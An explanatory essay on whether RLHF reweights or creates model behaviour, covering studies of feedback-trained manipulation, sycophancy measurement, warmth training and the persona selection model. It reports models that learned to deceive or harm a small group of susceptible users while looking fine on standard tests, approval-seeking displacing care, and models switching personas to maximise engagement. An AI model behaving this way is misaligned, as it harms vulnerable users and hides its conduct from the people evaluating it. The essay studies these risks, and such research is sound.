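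Yu and colleagues argue that their method does more than copy GPT-4o, since a copy could at best equal the original. But a copy can beat the original's average if only its best replies are kept. If the scores of individual conversations had a standard deviation of one point, always keeping the better of two would raise the average by 0.56 points, more than the 0.20 points that separated the two models. To test this explanation, researchers could draw many replies from the imitation-trained model and have the reward model pick the best. The main results don't include this comparison, so here too we can't tell whether reinforcement learning added new behaviour or selected from what the model could already do.

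The model did well with all five partners that Yu and colleagues tried, which they took as evidence against overfitting. In *SocialRL* (2026), a retest on the hard scenarios with other partners gave a less favourable result:

| Partner | Goal score, imitation only | Goal score, SOTOPIA-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.17 | 6.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.94 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4.49 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.11 | 4.34 |

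The advantage was large with a partner from the same model family and size, but it disappeared with the two most capable partners. The model probably learned, in part, how to get results from weaker partners. A test on new scenarios with a familiar partner would not have shown this.

### What negotiators learn from examples and from reward

The most direct evidence on whether reinforcement learning selects existing behaviour or adds new behaviour comes from bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares small models before training, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Before training, the models mostly made or accepted offers, and only 0–3% of their actions were outright rejections. The final model could reject a bad offer, explain why and propose another.

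In bargaining over second-hand goods, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) introduced tactics that were almost absent at the start, such as opening below the target price and citing outside reasons for a lower price. It also made the model less likely to reveal the price it was hoping for. Reinforcement learning then made the model hold its position more firmly and concede more slowly. The paper concludes that examples can widen a model's range of behaviour, while reward determines which parts of that range are useful.

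This resembles Yang's mathematics runs, in which SFT expanded what a model could solve and GRPO mostly sharpened it. But the evidence is a count of how often each tactic appeared in recorded games. Such a count could miss rare tactics that a search through many samples would find, so it can't show that those tactics were missing before SFT, or that reinforcement learning added none of its own. Tactics described as "almost absent" may also have occurred occasionally, in which case training could have amplified them.

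### When a few users reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training, using the user's approval as the reward. Language models played the users and rated its replies. The settings included therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as negative ones.

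When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model began to produce them within a few rounds. In the therapy-style conversations, for instance, it encouraged users' damaging habits. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the users in that setting reward such encouragement. The model learned to give harmful replies to those users while still treating the other 98% appropriately. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under this kind of training.

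The harmful behaviour carried over to new subjects within the same setting, and sometimes to other settings. Yet scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and after training with 2% susceptible users they matched the starting model's. The users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. But the experiment does show that a model can behave well on average while consistently treating a small group badly.

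Williams and colleagues write that the starting model acted "in almost entirely unproblematic ways", except in some of its advice on risky choices. It also agreed with users' political views fairly often before training. The researchers measured how often problematic replies occurred before and after training, sampling one reply per prompt. They drew 25 samples per prompt in a toxicity test, but that test had the model complete unfinished sentences rather than advise susceptible users. The measurements show that most of the harmful replies were uncommon at first, but not whether any were absent, so they can't establish whether training made existing behaviour more common or added new behaviour.

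One variant of the experiment gives better evidence that training added new behaviour. It used an even mix of susceptible and non-susceptible users, who could be told apart only by their favourite colour, and the model learned to treat them differently according to it. The experimenters had invented the link between colour and susceptibility, so the starting model had no basis for it. The starting model may already have been able to produce each reply, but the rule for who received which reply came from training. The reweighting formula allows this because it adjusts the replies to each prompt separately. Samples from the starting model could reveal the harmful replies but not the rule.

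### How a very rare reply becomes common

A behaviour can spread quickly under the selection rule that Williams and colleagues used. Suppose one reply in 1,000 shows it, raters always rank those replies highest, and each new model shows the behaviour as often as the top-rated sixteenth of replies did. Its share would rise to 1.6% after one round, 26% after two and 100% after three. But if it started in one reply in a million and each round had 2,000 replies, it would appear in only about one round in 500.

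Many social behaviours come in degrees, however, and then training can reach the extreme version through the milder ones. Suppose a user asks for support for a bad plan, and we place every possible reply on a scale of how strongly it supports the plan. The starting model's replies follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Replies above 5 are wholehearted encouragement. The reward rises by 1 for each step up the scale, and β is 1. Multiplying this bell curve by exp(r/β) moves it up the scale by 1 and leaves its width unchanged. If each round starts from the previous round's model, the curve moves up by 1 every time:

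| Rounds of training | Average support | Share of replies above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 740 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |

In the first round, a sample of 2,000 replies would have only a 0.06% chance of containing any wholehearted encouragement. The model could still move towards it by learning the general trend that more supportive replies get more reward. Real training may not follow the curve so closely, and a loss of variety would slow it by leaving fewer replies that are a little more supportive than average. Still, Williams and colleagues were surprised at how quickly harmful behaviour emerged from random sampling alone, and they suggest that their training method was good at finding small changes that raised the reward.

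The encouragement is "already present" in the starting model, but so is nearly any string of words, so we can't predict from this that it will make up half of the replies after five rounds.

A claim that a behaviour was present or absent therefore needs to state the number of attempts. If 10,000 replies from the starting model contain no instance of the behaviour, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.03%, or roughly one in 3,300. In the example, a kind of reply that began at that rate would make up a third of all replies after three rounds.

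## What is being reweighted when no answer is correct?

In mathematics with a sound verifier, the reward measures correctness, which is also the behaviour of interest. But a conversational reply can be agreeable, comforting, brief and useful at once, and training on a single approval score may make some of these qualities more common and others rarer. So whether RLHF amplifies care for people depends partly on how we describe the replies.

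### One training run, several amplified behaviours

Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem applies to any behaviour we can score, so what a training run appears to amplify depends on how we describe the behaviour.

Suppose the user who is panicking about a presentation now says they plan to stay up all night rewriting it. The starting model gives one of four replies, and β is 0.5. All the numbers are invented.

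| Reply | Agrees | Comforts | Brief | Useful | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do it, you'll be brilliant!" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 | 20% | 26% |
| Long and sympathetic, advises one practice and then sleep | No | Yes | No | Yes | 1.0 | 30% | 48% |
| "Don't. Go to bed." | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 30% | 12% |
| Dry hour-by-hour plan for the rewrite | Yes | No | No | Yes | 0.6 | 20% | 14% |

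Comforting replies rise from 50% to 74%, while brief ones fall from 50% to 38%. Useful replies fall from 80% to 74%, although the reply with the highest reward is a useful one. Agreement stays at 40%. Depending on which trait they measured, developers could truthfully report that training made the model kinder, made it less useful, or had no effect on sycophancy.

These changes also depend on the starting model. If it had given the sympathetic advice 70% of the time, and the blunt reply and the dry plan 5% of the time each, the same rewards would have raised the share of useful replies from 80% to 82%.

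The changes also don't reveal which quality earned the reward. The comforting replies score highest here, but the raters might have been responding to length, tone or good advice. To find out, researchers would have to change one quality and hold the others fixed, for instance by rewriting the blunt reply in a warmer tone with the same advice.

Mathematics has some of this ambiguity too. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewarding correct answers also made one model write more Python. But with a sound verifier, ideal training leaves the relative frequencies of correct responses unchanged, so it changes how common such a habit is only to the extent that the habit is associated with correctness. In conversation, the only counterpart to correctness is a high score from the reward model, which doesn't specify what traits raise the score.

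Even a single quality, such as sycophancy, can be hard to measure. *BASIL* (2025) notes that many sycophancy tests count how often a model changes its answer after the user objects. But changing the answer is reasonable if the objection contains good evidence. Counting only changes from right to wrong avoids this problem but requires a known correct answer. A model could become more willing to change its answers in general but no more willing to give up correct ones, so whether training appears to increase sycophancy can depend on the measure.

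### What could replace pass@k?

Pass@k has the same problem, because someone must first decide what counts as a success. Conversation has at least three possible substitutes, and each fails in a different way.

People could read every reply and mark the ones that are good enough. This stays closest to the original measure, but 1,000 replies to each of 100 prompts from two models would require 200,000 readings. Small errors also add up. If a reader wrongly approved 1% of bad replies, a model that never gives a good reply would appear to succeed 63% of the time at k = 100 and almost always at k = 1,000. If a second reader also had to approve each reply, and the two made independent mistakes, the false success rate at k = 1,000 would fall to about 10%. The second reader would not help if both were persuaded by the same false replies.

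Max@k, the highest score among k replies, is much easier to measure with a reward model, but it becomes less trustworthy as k grows. The best-of-N theorem of Shapira and colleagues shows that it depends mostly on the model's highest-scoring replies. The top 10% of replies supply 65% of the winners with ten samples, and the top 0.1% supply 63% with 1,000 samples.

A reply can reach that top 0.1% because it is excellent, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring reply's error then averages 1.1 points at k = 10 and 2.3 at k = 1,000. Its true quality rises by the same amount, so the larger sample does find better replies. But quality probably has a ceiling, since one reply can only help a nervous presenter so much. Once the sample contains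 replies near that ceiling, further attempts can raise the top score only by finding larger errors, which is reward-model over-optimisation within the test itself.

Scoring replies with a reward model also makes crossings hard to interpret. Suppose a starting model overtakes its RLHF version on max@k at 500 attempts. In mathematics with a sound verifier, that would suggest that training had made some solutions harder to reach. In conversation, the starting model's more varied replies might just include more strange ones that the reward model overrates. Having people judge the highest-scoring replies would help tell these explanations apart.

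The third possibility is to set categories of reply in advance, then estimate how often each model's replies fall into each category and how likely each category is to appear at least once in k attempts. For the presenter, the categories might be replies that comfort, replies that advise against the all-nighter, and replies that do both. Researchers wouldn't have to judge which reply is best, and they could find out whether candid replies had become rare while the average score improved.

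Sorting replies into fixed categories can reveal only the differences those categories name. A gentle correction and a condescending one might both count as "corrects the user". Labelling errors also limit the search for rare behaviour. If a classifier wrongly labels 1% of replies as candid, researchers can't use it to establish that a model is candid one time in 1,000. Fixing the categories beforehand at least stops researchers from trying twenty descriptions and reporting whichever one improved.

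Category shares seem the most useful starting point for determining whether chat training reweights existing behaviour or adds new behaviour, with people checking the rare cases and judging quality within each category. Max@k alone is the least informative of the three, particularly if it uses the same reward model as training did.

### The case for care surviving

Suppose we describe the behaviour being reweighted as care. On the hopeful view, the base model has already learned from human writing how a caring person replies, so RLHF does not have to create this behaviour. Since people usually like being treated with care, training on their approval should preserve or strengthen it.

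Much of this is plausible, since raters often prefer a considerate reply to a curt one. But the base model has also learned flattery from the same text. The argument holds only if raters' approval favours care over flattery, and on many prompts their approval may not distinguish between the two.

In the next example, a motive is a stable tendency that explains a model's choices across prompts, whether or not the model feels anything. The starting model acts from care with probability 0.6, choosing the reply that would help the person most. With probability 0.4 it acts from approval-seeking, choosing the reply that raters would like most. On 90% of prompts, both motives earn a reward of 0.8. On the other 10%, such as when a user who has left their job to write a novel shares a weak first chapter, care earns 0.5 and approval-seeking earns 1.0.

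Care has an average reward of 0.77 and approval-seeking has 0.82, a gap of 0.05. Reweighting multiplies the odds of approval-seeking against care by exp(0.05/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 1.11, and care's share falls from 0.6 to about 0.58. At β = 0.05 the factor is 2.72, and care's share falls to about 0.36, so a disagreement on one prompt in ten is enough to make approval-seeking the more common motive.

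This calculation assumes that one motive governs all prompts, so the model can't act from care on 90% of prompts and seek approval on the rest. If training adjusts each prompt separately, as the reweighting formula does, care stays at 0.6 on the 90% where both motives earn the same reward. On the other 10%, the reward gap is 0.5, and care falls to 0.36 at β = 0.5 and almost to zero at β = 0.05.

It also assumes that the two motives produce different replies on every prompt, even where raters like the replies equally. The KL penalty measures only changes in the replies, not changes in the motive behind them. If care and approval-seeking produce identical replies on the 90% of prompts where raters like both equally, the penalty applies to a shift between the motives only on the other 10%. The odds then change by a factor of exp(0.5/β) instead of exp(0.05/β).

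| Assumption | Care at β = 0.5 | Care at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One motive for all prompts, replies always differ | 58% | 36% |
| One motive for all prompts, replies differ only on the 10% | 36% | Under 0.01% |
| Motive set separately for each prompt | 60% on most prompts, 36% on the 10% | 60% on most prompts, under 0.01% on the 10% |

In the second row, care nearly disappears at β = 0.05, even though nine-tenths of the replies look the same as before. The penalty does the least to preserve care when the two motives are hardest to tell apart in ordinary conversation.

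Approval-seeking doesn't win in every version of the example. A model that flatters clumsily may annoy raters, and if care earned 0.5 more than approval-seeking on another tenth of the prompts, the average gap would disappear. If better-informed raters gave care 0.9 instead of 0.5 on the difficult prompts, care would fall only to 55% in the first row at β = 0.05. But a model that predicts raters perfectly can always find the reply they like most, so care can at best tie with approval-seeking. The objection is therefore more serious for capable models than for clumsy ones.

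### When behaviour doesn't reveal the motive

The example states the motive behind each reply, but a developer sees only the replies. A reply that comforts a grieving user well could come from either care or approval-seeking. Tests on ordinary requests may contain few prompts where the two motives would lead to different replies. If only one prompt in 1,000 did so, a random test of 500 prompts would have a 61% chance of containing no such prompt.

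Researchers could deliberately look for prompts where the pleasing reply differs from the candid one, but raters may not recognise them, since these are the cases where the pleasing reply looks best. A candid answer also wouldn't prove that a model had learned candour, because a model trained to win approval might give candid answers to evaluators who like them.

A better test would keep the user's needs fixed and vary the tastes of a panel described in the prompt as grading the reply. The panel could be fond of reassurance in one version and of criticism in another. If the advice to the novelist changed with the panel's taste, approval would be influencing it. Unchanged advice would be weaker evidence that the model cares about the novelist, since the model might have ignored the panel or treated the description as a test.

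### Looking inside the model

Two identical replies might also come from different processes inside the network. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for such differences among three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user extravagantly. They used only arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view, so ignorance did not explain why a model then accepted a claim such as 18 − 12 = 5.

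As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers found a direction associated with a behaviour by averaging these lists over responses that showed the behaviour and subtracting the average over responses that did not. They compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false claims were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of 0.99. Their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both throughout. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in its early layers and to distinguish true claims from false ones later.

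The researchers then added each direction to the model's internal state or subtracted it. Adding the direction for false agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0. The effect was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding the praise direction changed praise by 39 points and another behaviour by 8.

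This test separates the two kinds of agreement less clearly than it appears to, because before the intervention the model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. Strengthening a single general tendency to agree would also have raised false agreement while leaving true agreement at its maximum. Weakening it would have lowered true agreement while leaving false agreement near zero. A test on harder questions has less of this problem because the model already agreed with misinformation in about half of its responses. In that test, each agreement direction still affected its own behaviour about three to four and a half times as much as the others.

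Even a clean separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement would not show why a model agrees. The two differ in whether the claim is true, so the internal difference may come from the model detecting a falsehood. A model seeking approval would also agree with true claims, so "genuine" agreement in this experiment does not mean care. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, and they studied finished models without tracking these directions during RLHF.

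Their results support measuring several behaviours separately. Training a model to stop accepting false claims might leave its flattery unchanged, and a single sycophancy score could hide this. The categories may need to be even finer. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that no earlier work had tried to divide sycophantic agreement into subtypes.

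### Training a model to sound warm

Behaviours that researchers can change separately may still change together in ordinary training. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five chat models on conversations rewritten to make each reply warmer without changing its content. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

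Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed in most of the models, so a broad loss of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

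This study used SFT, so it provides no direct evidence about what RLHF does. Its preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), points out that a harmful association between warmth and error can appear without any reward for pleasing people. The preprint also reports that instructing two of the original models to be warmer raised errors by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than training did. The association was therefore partly present before the warmth training.

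Ibrahim and colleagues expected this result because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and a model trained on their writing may learn warmth and accommodation together. Even if reweighting preserves the care found in human writing, it may also preserve the white lies that are sometimes part of it. But all five models had already been through chat training, which may have strengthened or created the association between warmth and accommodation.

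The effect of the user's mood is weak evidence about whether warm models' extra errors come from avoiding disapproval or from misplaced comfort. When users made no personal remark, warm models' error rate was 7.4 points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger made no significant difference. A tendency to avoid disapproval might have increased errors most with angry users, so the pattern looks a little more like misplaced comfort. However, the anger wasn't necessarily directed at the model, and someone who seeks approval may also be especially gentle with a sad person.

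The study defines warmth as how far a reply leads people to infer good intentions, and a reply can do this without helping them. Warmth is therefore a risky proxy for anyone who wants to amplify care.

### Selecting a character

The care example assumed that one motive governs every prompt. *The persona selection model*, an essay by researchers at Anthropic, gives a reason to think something similar could happen. It proposes that a base model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, from human writing, and that chat training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example acts as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, so personas that would have given the rewarded reply become more likely.

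Suppose the starting model gives a caring persona a probability of 60% and an approval-seeking one 40%. The caring persona would praise the novelist's weak chapter 10% of the time and the approval-seeking persona 90% of the time. If training reinforced one such reply and the model updated exactly by Bayes' rule, the caring persona's share would fall to 14%. Reinforcing an honest reply instead would raise it to 93%. A reply that both personas were equally likely to give would change nothing, however often training reinforced it. Real updates don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it shows how a few prompts on which the personas differ could shape behaviour on all the others.

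The essay's best-known evidence is that training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a desire to harm people. On the persona account, inserting security flaws for no reason is evidence of a malicious character. When the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the same training does not have this broad effect, presumably because following such a request is weak evidence of malice. The account therefore implies that the behaviour training strengthens depends on the request as well as the reply. Rewarding praise for the weak chapter should do more damage if the user asked for an honest review than if they asked for encouragement before a difficult day. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same praise, each with a different one of these requests.

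In the LessWrong discussion of *The persona selection model*, a reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that remained harmless after training on such code would also have seemed to fit. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance. An author replied that the training examples looked deliberate, and that the relevant fact was the increase in malice compared with the original model. The author also pointed to a model trained on outdated bird names that began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century, which the reader conceded was harder to explain away. The objection still applies to care and approval-seeking, because the persona account doesn't predict which of them RLHF will select until we know how each affects the model's behavior on the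 training prompts and what raters reward.

Another reader suggested that heavy reinforcement learning may distort the selected persona instead of choosing a different one. The Assistant might keep describing itself as honest while its standard of honesty gradually loosens. This would be hard to describe as reweighting among human characters, since the result might not resemble any person in the training text. In its own summary, *Persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is unsure how completely personas explain present models and whether longer training will make models less persona-like. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, an essay that applies the theory to three alignment techniques, concludes that whether each technique aligns the model or just its mask depends on how much of the model's behaviour its persona explains.

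*The persona selection model* also describes a case in which the choice between a caring persona and an approval-seeking one would be the wrong thing to study. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and then switch to another persona. No single persona would have engagement as its goal, but the system as a whole would. A chatbot could pursue approval in the same way, by offering each user whichever sincere character that user likes best. Samples from the base model would not reveal this switching rule, just as they would not reveal the favourite-colour rule in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and here every reply might also be one that a caring person could have written.
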